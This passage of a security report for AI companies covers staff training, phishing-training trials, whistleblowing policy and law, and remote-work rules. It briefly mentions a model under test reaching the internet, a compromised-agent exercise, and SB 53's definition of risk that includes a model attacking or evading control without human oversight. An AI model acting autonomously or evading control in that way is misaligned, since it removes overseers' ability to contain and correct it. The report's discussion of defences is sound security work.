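| Researchers with access to insights | 3 hours: core, OPSEC and compartments | 3.5 hours: modules, incident discussion, threat modelling | 3.5 hours: modules, threat modelling, conference rehearsal | 10 hours |
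| Engineers who run training clusters | 3 hours: core, privileged accounts and agents | 3.5 hours: modules, incident discussion, threat modelling | 5.5 hours: modules, threat modelling, compromised-agent exercise | 12 hours |
| Executives and their assistants | 2 hours: core, briefing on travel and meeting rooms | 3.5 hours: modules, incident discussion, impersonation exercise | 0.5 hours: modules | 6 hours |
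| Recruiters | 2 hours: core, false candidates | 1.5 hours: modules, incident discussion | 1.5 hours: modules, practice interview | 5 hours |
| Contractors | 1 hour: core | 0.5 hours: modules | 0.5 hours: modules | 2 hours, plus the role session for any special access |

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 150 are researchers with access to insights, 40 run training clusters, 20 are executives or assistants, and 15 are recruiters. The plan takes 4,500 hours of staff time, an average of four and a half hours per employee. Giving everyone the cluster engineers' programme would take 12,000 hours, and most of the extra time would go to people who never manage an agent or a privileged account.

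Executives and assistants do their exercise in the first half of the year because the call-back rule works only if leaders accept it. The conference rehearsal should move to the two weeks before the team's largest conference. Existing staff should complete the "before access" sessions within the programme's first month, starting with those who have access to the most sensitive material.

In month six, the training team asks a sample of staff from each role what they have done differently and compares the answers with records where it can. If cluster engineers still let agents use their logins, the team should find out how long it takes to get an agent its own account, because another module probably won't help.

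## What trials of awareness training have found

Most research on security training concerns phishing, because clicks on a fake message are easy to count. Employers usually combine simulated phishing with embedded training, in which anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Large field studies have found that this training prevents few clicks, and in one, trained staff did worse than untrained staff. An AI company should therefore not rely on phishing training to keep thieves out of its accounts, though training has other uses that these studies did not test.

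### Four field studies

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the four trials, compared several kinds of training page at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed staff at a large company for 15 months. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a shorter trial, examined which part of embedded training has an effect. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested two courses at an American financial technology firm. All four assigned employees to groups at random, so the groups should have differed only in what they received.

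| Study | Employees and messages | What the groups received |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 hospital staff; one message a month for eight months in 2023 | One of four training pages after a click, or an error page |
| Lain and colleagues, 15-month study | 14,733 staff in logistics, finance, transport and IT; eight messages, 2019–20 | A training page or none; some also saw a warning above the message |
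| Lain and colleagues, six-week study | 4,554 staff of a company in Switzerland; three messages in 2021 | Training at once, the next day or never; a threat, a reward or neither |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 staff; one message each, 2024–25 | A lecture course, the same course with exercises, or no course before the test |

### How much the training changed

In San Diego, employees in the training groups clicked on phishing lures 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, so training prevented about 17 clicks per 1,000 messages. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the number of clicks that remained. Three of the ten lures still drew clicks from more than 15 percent of every group. By the eighth month, 56 percent of all staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven messages.

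Every employee there also had to take a general security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently people had completed it and how often they clicked. Staff who were more than a year past their last course did no worse than those who had just finished it. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because a course whose benefit never faded would produce the same result, although earlier research suggests that the benefit does fade.

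In the 15-month study, Lain and colleagues counted "dangerous actions", such as entering a password on the fake site or enabling the macros in an attached file. Surprisingly, staff in the training groups took such an action on 4.6 percent of messages, compared with 3.7 percent in the groups without training. One possible reason is that the training page reassured staff. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43 percent said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it.

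Rozema and Davis found that 10.5 percent of trained staff clicked, against 9.8 percent of untrained staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their title claims more than this result can support. Almost everyone at the firm had to take the annual course for compliance, which left only 462 people in the control group. With so few, the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more, a range that includes the benefit seen in San Diego.

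Their data also hint that training helped more against convincing messages. Trained staff seem to have clicked on easy lures more often than untrained staff did, but the effect of training was nine to ten percentage points better on hard lures. Rozema and Davis call this pattern non-significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Probably fewer than 200 people in the control group received a hard lure, so the result needs replicating before a company relies on it.

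Such findings can be unstable. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an earlier poster by Rozema and Davis (2025), states that interactive training raised reporting by 37 percent. The poster gives a sample of about 4,000 and apparently covers part of the same trial. In the full paper, 9.9 percent of the interactive group reported the message, compared with 8.9 percent of the control group, a relative rise of 11 percent that may be due to chance.

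### The reminder and the lesson

Few people read the training pages. In the San Diego trial, over half of training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. People who close a page at once can't learn much from it, but they do find out that they have just fallen for a fake message.

The six-week trial separated these two effects. Some employees who failed a test saw no lesson but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. People in the control group never learned that they had failed. Among employees who fell for at least one message, 10 of 127 in the control group fell for all three, compared with 1 of 151 who saw the training page and 2 of 136 who received only the warning email. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people to be careful.

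That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on small numbers, and the email contained a threat as well as a reminder. The study's interviews with 25 employees support it. Many of those who had failed repeatedly already knew the signs of a phishing email but had too many messages to get through to look for them. One described the routine as "You just click: Next, next, next".

Other changes to the programme made little difference. Training the next day worked as well as training on the spot, and promising a box of chocolates did not increase reporting. Compulsory training did not help people who had failed twice, but the main comparison included only about 21 of them.

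A fading reminder could also explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Messages arrived a few weeks apart in the short trial but about every two months in the long one, so people in the long one may have relaxed again between messages. But fading doesn't explain why the trained groups in the long study did worse.

Some evidence suggests that a better lesson would help. San Diego employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who received the exercise but did not finish it. Those who finished may simply have been more diligent. Ho and colleagues reply that people who finished the static page showed no such advantage, as they probably would have if diligence were the whole explanation. But the interactive version required an answer to every question, so it may have selected for diligence more strongly.

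A newer study suggests that the wording of the training page matters. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 17 phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Much of that gap existed because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for this, they estimate that a click followed by the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The rise was larger when the next message used the same kind of persuasion, so the page did not protect people well even against a familiar trick.

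The rise almost disappeared when the page discussed the emotions and mental shortcuts that the lure had exploited and also urged staff to report such messages. A company can easily copy that design, but it may not get the same result. This was not a trial, and each page accompanied only one message, so the message itself may have caused the difference.

### The lure matters more than the course

In San Diego, 1.8 percent of recipients fell for a fake notice about an account password, while 30.8 percent fell for one about the vacation policy. No course in the four trials had an effect nearly as large as that difference.

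NIST's Phish Scale is a method for rating this difficulty. Raters look for cues that could give the message away, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious link, and judge how closely its subject matches the recipient's normal work. A message with few cues and a close match is hard to detect. Using the scale, Rozema and Davis found click rates of 7.0 percent for easy messages, 8.7 percent for medium ones and 15.0 percent for hard ones.

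AI is likely to make more phishing messages hard to detect. A language model can write without the mistakes that many courses teach people to look for, so a course built around bad grammar will probably lose most of its value. An attacker can also use a model to adapt a message to each recipient's work. Rozema and Davis raise the problem of AI-written lures and question whether the Phish Scale will remain useful, but they did not test it. None of the four trials compared AI-written lures with human-written ones. Until a trial does, the 15 percent for hard messages is a more sensible planning figure than the 7 percent for easy ones.

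### Why other studies find benefits

Many earlier studies found that training works. According to the review by Ho and colleagues, most research on awareness courses gave volunteers, often students, a quiz or a set of emails to sort before and after the course. People scored higher afterwards. These studies may well be right about what they measured, but someone who can spot a fake email when asked to look for one may still miss it while busy at work.

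In some of these studies, the gain in knowledge was gone after four or five months, and in another after one month. A test on the day of the course will therefore overstate what employees remember when a real attack comes. Volunteers also pay more attention than a whole workforce does. Participants in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on the training, while the typical San Diego employee closed the page within seconds.

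Several studies in real workplaces also reported falling click rates, but without a control group. Suppose a company sends San Diego's vacation-policy message in January and its password message in June. Its click rate could fall from 30.8 to 1.8 percent, an apparent improvement of 94 percent, even if nobody learned anything. Companies that sell training have a commercial reason to publish such figures. Lain and colleagues note that the industry credits its training with improvements but does not report controlled experiments. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, two of the San Diego researchers, Dameff and Mirian, ask whether vendors should collect, share and analyse the data.

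Statistical corrections cannot always replace a control group. Hydari and colleagues applied different methods to the same university logs and got results ranging from an 8.8-point fall in later clicking to an 11.6-point rise. They regard the fall, which would have suggested that the training worked, as an artefact of a standard technique.

Some favourable evidence is harder to dismiss. *An Overview of Phishing Victimization* (2022) describes a project that taught participants mindfulness, meaning to pause and pay attention, along with rules for handling messages. The researchers then sent a fake attack asking for university passwords, and the training had made people less likely to respond. The test measured behaviour, and its result fits the finding that attention is the main problem. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations that found fewer security incidents where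 staff spent more time on training, but organisations that invest in training probably invest in other defences too.

Lain and colleagues report that large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are inconclusive about whether gains in knowledge help. The randomised trials are a better guide to what a company can expect from its staff because they measured what employees did during ordinary work.

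### One click can be enough

Even a much better course would leave a large company exposed, because an attacker may need only one person to make a mistake. If each of n recipients independently falls for a lure with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who receive the lure | Each has a 15% chance | Each has a 2% chance | Each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
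| 1,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain (99.996%) |
| 100 | Almost certain | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 80.3% | 18.3% | 9.6% |

Halving each person's risk of falling for a lure from 2 to 1 percent would be a far larger relative improvement than the San Diego training achieved, but if 1,000 people receive the lure, at least one would still almost certainly fall for it. If only 10 people receive it, the chance that at least one falls for it is 18.3 percent without any training, and 9.6 percent if training halves the individual risk.

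The formula assumes that people act independently, but one employee may warn the others, or a whole team may be rushing to meet the same deadline. Such links usually make at least one mistake somewhat less likely than the table suggests. But attackers can also try again, which makes a mistake more likely. If they send ten people a new lure every month and each person has a 1 percent chance of falling for each lure, the chance of at least one success within a year is about 70 percent.

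The first consequence is that fewer people should have access to anything valuable. Restricting access helps only if the other 990 accounts offer no route to the same material. The outside researchers who reached OpenAI's shared code repository said they got there through ordinary employees' accounts. The table's first column shows that a small group is not enough by itself, since one of the ten would probably still fall for a hard-to-spot lure.

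### Controls that work after a mistake

Phishing-resistant authentication protects an account even when its owner believes a fake message. When an employee registers a hardware key or passkey, the device creates a secret tied to the real website's address. At each login, the device uses it to sign a fresh challenge from the site. A fake site has a different address, so the device has no secret to use there. Passwords and six-digit codes lack this protection because an employee can type them into a fake site and the attacker can enter them on the real one seconds later.

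Ho and colleagues recommend hardware keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. They tested neither, so their trial shows that training is weak but not how much better the alternatives are. The case for hardware keys rests on how they work, and it is strong specifically for preventing stolen logins. Password managers protect less well, since a determined employee can still copy the password into the wrong page.

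The 15-month study tested one technical aid, a warning shown above the simulated messages. Employees who saw a short warning took 998 dangerous actions, while a similar-sized group without warnings took 2,994. A longer warning that listed the suspicious features did not do significantly better. The benefit would probably be smaller in normal use, because Lain and colleagues put no warnings on genuine email that looked suspicious, and staff may have learned that a warning always meant a fake.

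Attackers can also bypass a secure login. Three of the eight messages in that study carried a malicious attachment, which a hardware key would not block. An attacker may also ask an employee to send a file, or persuade the help desk to register a new key for someone who has supposedly lost theirs. Managed devices can stop many dangerous files from running, and a strict recovery procedure protects against the help-desk trick if staff follow it even when the caller sounds senior and upset.

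### What training is still for

None of the four trials took place at an AI company, and Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to software engineering firms. In their study, office staff who used computers all day fell for fewer messages than staff who used a single specialised program, and reported a larger share of the messages. AI researchers may therefore click less often than hospital staff. But both Lain studies simulated mass mailings with no personal details, whereas a spy might spend weeks writing to one researcher about her own paper.

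The click rates may not carry over to an AI company, but the small effect of training probably does, because researchers also read email in a hurry and can close a training page after five seconds. An AI company will find it hard to prove otherwise with its own data, since detecting a 1.7-point difference with a single test message would take more than 5,000 people in each group. In a company of 1,000, a slightly better result after the annual course is therefore weak evidence that the course worked.

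The case for training is stronger when it does something other than prevent clicks. It can show staff how to report a suspicious message, which helps the company even after someone else has fallen for it. It can also prepare people for rare but serious decisions, such as whether to reset an administrator's login after an urgent phone call. Phishing training often repeats what people already know, but a new engineer may never have heard of the call-back rule. People also have more time to think about a decision that comes up twice a year than about their eightieth email of the day.

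Approaches in person are the clearest case, since no login control can stop them. The trials did not examine such conversations, so they neither justify abandoning this training nor prove that it works. Until better evidence is available, a company should favour short rehearsals over lectures and hold them close to the event, since the effect of reminders seems to fade.

The time for extra rehearsal can come from the phishing course. If 1,000 employees each spend an hour a year learning to spot fake emails, halving the course would free 500 hours. That is enough to give 190 researchers and cluster engineers two more hours of rehearsal each, with 120 hours left for the help desk and the executives' assistants.

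## Getting staff to report problems and managers to act on them

Some employees will fall for a fake message even after training, but one quick report can protect everyone else who received it. Staff also notice things that software isn't set up to detect, such as a stranger's odd questions or a test environment that nobody monitors. The company benefits only if staff report what they notice and somebody with authority responds.

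### How early staff can detect an attack

The 15-month phishing study by Lain and colleagues also tested whether employees could detect attacks as a group. About 21,000 employees could report suspicious messages with a button in their email program. Of the reports on simulated messages, about 10 percent arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20 percent within 15 minutes, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the study.

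On average, 68 percent of employees' reports were correct, or 79 percent if reports of spam count as correct. An automatic filter sorted the reports first, which left IT staff only about 1.5 emails a day to judge. In the last five months, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The five-minute claim is a little optimistic. If each report has a 10 percent chance of arriving that quickly, the chance of at least one is 93 percent with 25 reports but only 57 percent with 8. The chance of at least one report within half an hour is about 94 percent even with 8.

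The method works less well against a message written for a few researchers. Even frequent computer users reported only 22 percent of the simulated messages. At that rate, if a spy sends a message to five people, there is a 29 percent chance that none of them reports it.

Employees who learned they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. The comparison group included people who had only reported harmless messages, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference. Still, a short reply takes little effort, and earlier research that Lain and colleagues cite found that people hesitate to report when they cannot see what happens to a report or have to wait for an answer.

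### Why people stay silent

Staff have similar reasons for keeping quiet about larger problems. An engineer who warned about shared passwords last year and heard nothing back will probably not report the next problem. People also stay silent when it is unclear who is responsible. A researcher who notices that a test environment can reach the internet may assume that the infrastructure team knows, while the infrastructure team assumes that the researchers wanted it that way.

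Others fear the consequences for themselves. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a study for the US State Department in which researchers spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of leading AI companies. Many of those who shared concerns expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, claims that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' reporting policies.

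Aviation and health care have tried to reduce the fear of blame through a "just culture". An organisation with a just culture punishes gross negligence and deliberate violations, but not honest mistakes that are reasonable for a person's training and experience. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

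David Marx, who helped bring the idea into hospitals, advised managers to console someone who slips, coach someone who has drifted into a risky habit, and punish someone who knowingly ignores a serious danger. At an AI company, an engineer who types her password into a fake login page and calls the security team at once should get help and thanks. If a colleague keeps access keys in a shared notebook because his whole team does, he needs coaching, and the team needs a better place for its keys. Someone who copies training code to a personal account despite a clear warning should face discipline.

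There is some evidence for just culture, but it is not conclusive. In a small 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more recorded medication errors where nurses rated their managers more highly, probably because those nurses were more willing to report errors. Research on phishing tests gives little support for punishment. In the six-week trial, threatening staff with compulsory training worked no better than showing them a training page, though this result does not show whether threats make people hide real mistakes.

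If staff report a mistake in time, the security team can still lock an account or wipe a laptop. In the 15-month study, only 6 percent of employees who took a dangerous action and saw no training page reported the message immediately. Many of the others probably never realised their mistake, but fear of a penalty would give those who did a reason to keep quiet.

### A path from warning to decision

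One reporting path should cover suspicious emails, bugged rooms and complaints that managers are ignoring a risk, so that staff don't have to work out which department handles which problem. The table shows a workable path alongside the *Raising Concerns Policy* that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January.

| Step | A workable rule | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| One easy channel | One address and phone number for every security concern; the team that receives reports sorts them | Several routes, including an anonymous Integrity Line; the Compliance team tracks the concerns it receives |
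| Acknowledgement | Within one working day, or at once for a suspected intrusion | Within two business days for misconduct, as an aim |
| Named owner | One person who can fix the problem and is not its subject | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest |
| Decision with reasons | A repair date, or a signed statement that accepts the risk and explains why | For AI safety concerns, a review of whether the right people decided with enough information |
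| Answer to the reporter | The decision and the reasons, as far as confidentiality allows | An update within 30 days for misconduct; notice of the end of the review for anonymous safety concerns |
| Escalation | The reporter can send a refusal to a board committee | Compliance may escalate to senior leaders or a board committee |

OpenAI's deadlines appear only in its procedure for misconduct, which mainly covers people who break laws or company policies. An employee who warns that too many colleagues can open a code repository isn't accusing anyone of misconduct. The procedure for AI safety concerns may cover such a warning, but it sets no deadline. OpenAI should apply the same deadlines to security weaknesses that are nobody's fault.

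AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It also finds no appeal process, no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome of their report, and no published measure of how well the system works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that OpenAI provided a public link to its whistleblowing policy when asked in November 2025, while other companies kept theirs private or declined to answer.

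**Example – an open test environment**

Suppose an engineer reports on Monday that a model under test can reach the internet. The security team replies that afternoon and names the head of research infrastructure as the person responsible for fixing the problem. On Wednesday he declines to close the connection before a launch in three weeks, and writes that the repair would stop two experiments. The engineer thinks three weeks is too long, so she presses the "escalate" button on her report. The CISO agrees with her but a vice-president does not, so the report goes to the board's security committee with both sets of reasons. The committee asks for the connection to be closed within two days. If it had accepted the delay, its members would have known which risk they were taking.

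### Warnings at OpenAI

Several accounts suggest that OpenAI's managers have not always handled warnings this way. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, reported for The New York Times that two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full report on DT Next, executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

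The two employees are unnamed, but the reporters saw messages, which are fairly strong evidence that the employees gave the warnings. The claim that nothing changed rests on the employees' word. Closer monitoring may not have prevented the incident, though it might have alerted somebody sooner. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security concern seriously, has internal channels for safety issues and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. He acknowledged "a need to move faster".

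One of those researchers disputes that OpenAI acted immediately. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, said that his team reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chat logs on a compromised device. He said the report went unresolved in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted the company's CISO, Dane Stuckey, and friends who worked there, after which OpenAI fixed the flaw. Few people who find a flaw have friends inside the company. Wardle spoke under his own name, so his account is easier to check than the employees'.

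A hostile first response can also discourage reports. After Hacktron disclosed its July break-in, Stuckey wrote on Slack that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to messages the Times saw. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) notes that in November OpenAI promised to increase its rewards for critical findings more than fourfold, but gave no amounts.

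In the November 2026 Reuters report published by NDTV, five unnamed people said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Three unnamed people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers stress-test models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its tools regularly, which does not contradict the claim about the past.

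People whose advice managers rejected may remember a considered refusal as indifference. Newspapers also rarely cover warnings that turned out to be wrong, so these reports cannot show how often OpenAI's managers misjudged a warning. The board could check this if managers recorded their decisions and reasons in writing.

### The Aschenbrenner memo

The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo shows what can happen when an employee takes a warning to the board without an agreed procedure for doing so. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises his account. He wrote that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets, and showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to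 a couple of board members. He said leaders were very unhappy about this and that the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information cited one unnamed person who said the reason was an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing sensitive details, and that this was normal at the time. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it dismissed him rather than warning him again.

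OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report republished by The Star. A longer version of her statement on CryptoSlate adds that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. He says the incident happened while he worked there, so the two sides either disagree about the date or mean different incidents.

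It is not clear from the public evidence why OpenAI dismissed him, and both the document and the memo may have contributed. But colleagues who believed his account had good reason to fear writing to the board. A company can reduce that fear by giving staff a written right to contact a board committee, and by requiring someone outside the reporter's chain of command to approve any discipline against them in the year after a report. Reporters could still be disciplined for real leaks, but their own managers could not use a minor leak as a pretext to punish them for reporting.

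### Confidentiality agreements and legal protection

An engineer who explains a security weakness usually has to describe something secret, so a warning can conflict with a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about such agreements. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that people who spoke out risked losing equity they had already earned. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* describes whistleblowers' complaints that OpenAI's contracts also discouraged employees from talking to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protects the right to make protected disclosures, which are reports for which the law forbids punishment.

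OpenAI still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets in any other way. That is reasonable, but before they speak, employees need to know which disclosures the law protects. Confidentiality agreements should therefore name the authorities that staff may contact. Inside the company, each compartment needs someone authorised to receive reports, so that its members can raise a problem without breaking its rules.

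California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report problems. It bars developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report certain dangers or violations to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or the right people inside the company (Counsel Stack, 2025). Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this could include anyone who works on information security, but a court may have to decide. The table applies the law to five invented cases.

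| Case | Legal protection in California |
|---|---|
| A covered employee tells the Attorney General that a model may carry out a cyberattack on its own and cause over $1 billion in damage | Yes, if the belief is reasonable |
| Any employee tells a regulator that a large developer is breaking a security promise in its published safety framework | Probably, because breaking the framework breaks the law |
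| An engineer warns that too many colleagues can read research code, which breaks no law | Probably not |
| A contractor gives one of these warnings | Usually not, since the law covers employees |
| An employee posts a warning online | Not explicitly |

Ordinary security problems often fall outside the law because it sets a high threshold for danger. A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also either help create a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A rival's theft of a training method would not by itself meet this definition.

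An employee who sues must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. That rule would have helped someone in Aschenbrenner's position only if his memo had counted as a protected report. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a private lawsuit is the larger threat to a rich company.

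SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Developers do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing, although the company may do both in practice.

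A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill some of the gaps by covering contractors and reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, but it was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Companies can offer similar protection now by writing it into employment and contractor agreements. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it explicitly grants one and the employment contract does not override it.

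## Setting the remote-work policy

Employees can report only what they notice, and they notice less when they work in different places. No colleague is there when a visitor reads a researcher's screen at her home or a thief takes her laptop on a train. A company can address this without bringing everyone back to the office, by requiring managed devices wherever people work and restricting a short list of tasks to its own premises.

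### What changes outside the office

A company controls the network and locks in its own office, and mostly controls who sits near whom. At home, a researcher's laptop may share an old router with other people's devices. In a café, an attacker can set up a Wi-Fi network with the café's name for customers to join. A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between the laptop and the company, protects against much of this, but not against someone nearby reading the screen.

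Sound can also reveal information. Someone who overhears one side of a phone call may learn that an experiment failed. RAND's report on protecting model weights (2024) cites a 2023 study in which researchers used machine learning to work out what a person was typing from the sound of the keys.

A stolen laptop can give a thief the files stored on it and a way into the company's systems. In 2006 a burglar at a government employee's home took a laptop containing the personal details of millions of US veterans. The authorities recovered it with the data apparently intact, but encryption would have made the loss much less alarming.

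When staff travel, they take their devices to places where other people control access. RAND cites a 2018 report on hackers who could forge a master key to millions of hotel rooms, and a 2017 case in which border officers held a NASA scientist, a US citizen by birth, until he unlocked his phone. A strong password offers little protection if officers can detain the person who knows it, so it is safest to cross a border with a laptop that holds no sensitive data.

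Staff at some AI companies seem to have paid little attention to these risks. Gladstone AI studied security at AI companies for the US State Department. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that insiders had described people taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks and working there. The firm had also learned of individuals running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision.

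Gladstone didn't name the companies, to protect its sources, and gave no count, so readers can't tell from its account how common the habit was. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The account is also more than two years old. By October 2026 OpenAI was telling employees to use privacy screens on public transport, which suggests it had thought about the risk but still expected some people to work there.

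### RAND's restrictions on work with insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tighten the rules on remote work at each level of their benchmark for protecting algorithmic insights. The table shows what the rules would mean for a researcher who wants to work from home.

| Level | Main rule | What she can do at home |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | The company manages every phone, laptop and tablet that reaches systems holding insights, and can wipe it remotely | Most of her normal work |
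| ISL3 | No personal devices for research; limits on copying, printing and screen capture | Most of her work, but only on a managed device, and without moving text to other machines |
| ISL4 | Access only from a small set of approved, fixed office locations | Work that involves no sensitive insights |
| ISL5 | All work on insights takes place on secured company premises | The same, and she cannot discuss insights by phone either |

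The ban on personal devices at ISL3 applies even when an employee could connect through a VPN or a remote desktop. With a remote desktop, the files stay on the company's computer and the employee's machine only displays them, so someone who steals the machine doesn't get the files. But if the machine is infected, an attacker can record the screen and every password the employee types.

Limits on copying and screen capture work best against carelessness. They stop a researcher from pasting a training recipe into her personal notes, but not from photographing the screen with her phone. A company that allows ISL3 work at home therefore still depends on its researchers' honesty and on compartments that restrict how much material each researcher can open.

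In systems at this level, access can also depend on the circumstances of a login. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include location and the condition of the device among the possible factors. For example, a company could let a researcher open her project from her home in Oakland on an updated laptop but refuse the same request from an unfamiliar network in another country.

At ISL4, RAND's detailed appendix limits remote work to offices that meet set conditions for physical security, network connections and monitoring. This excludes working while travelling or at shared desks in coworking spaces, even with a VPN. A small branch office can qualify, which matters for staff who live far from headquarters. RAND's summary permits remote work "from only approved fixed locations", which could be misread to include a well-protected study at home.

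Even ISL5 bans remote work only for tasks that involve access to algorithmic insights or to systems that can administer them. Payroll staff could still work from home, but administrators could not manage the research servers from there, even if they knew nothing about the research.

### Why the rules for weights are different

RAND's 2024 report restricts remote work but never bans it outright. For the second security level, SL2, it recommends "stringent remote work policies", which forbid using work devices for personal activities, sharing devices or logins, and connecting to company systems over unprotected Wi-Fi. Authorised staff working remotely can use a VPN to access code that interacts with the weights. They need a hardware key for every such action, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. Staff should be able to report a lost or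 stolen device very easily and without blame, so that the company can deactivate it remotely.

At SL3, the company controls how much information leaves the server that holds the weights. RAND suggests letting approved researchers run their own code there but giving each a quota of output, such as one gigabyte a month. Many leading models take up a terabyte or more. At one gigabyte a month, a thief who controlled one researcher's account would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy could also be dangerous. If a tenth of the data were enough, the theft would still take more than eight years.

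A data-transfer quota like this does not protect a training recipe, because ten pages of text would use a tiny fraction of it. Engineers can set a quota low enough to protect a file as large as the model weights, wherever its users are, but any quota that lets people work would also let a short secret out. This is a good reason to restrict remote work with insights such as training recipes earlier and more strictly than remote work with weights.

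Some work with weights still has to be done on site. Another of RAND's options at SL3 lets engineers use the weights freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. At SL5, staff may connect to the isolated network from outside only for uses critical to production, and must do everything else locally and in person.

### NIST's guide to remote access

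RAND's reports concentrate on protecting weights and insights, not on organising remote access for ordinary staff. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device Security* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) covers that subject. Security staff often call the guide SP 800-46 Revision 2.

The guide advises organisations to assume that a thief will get hold of a device and try to use it, so they should encrypt its storage or keep no sensitive data on it, and require more than one form of authentication. They should also assume that someone is eavesdropping on outside networks, so the laptop and the company's server should encrypt their traffic and verify each other's identity. Because some devices will pick up malicious software, the company should check a device's condition before granting access and put devices returning to the office on a separate network.

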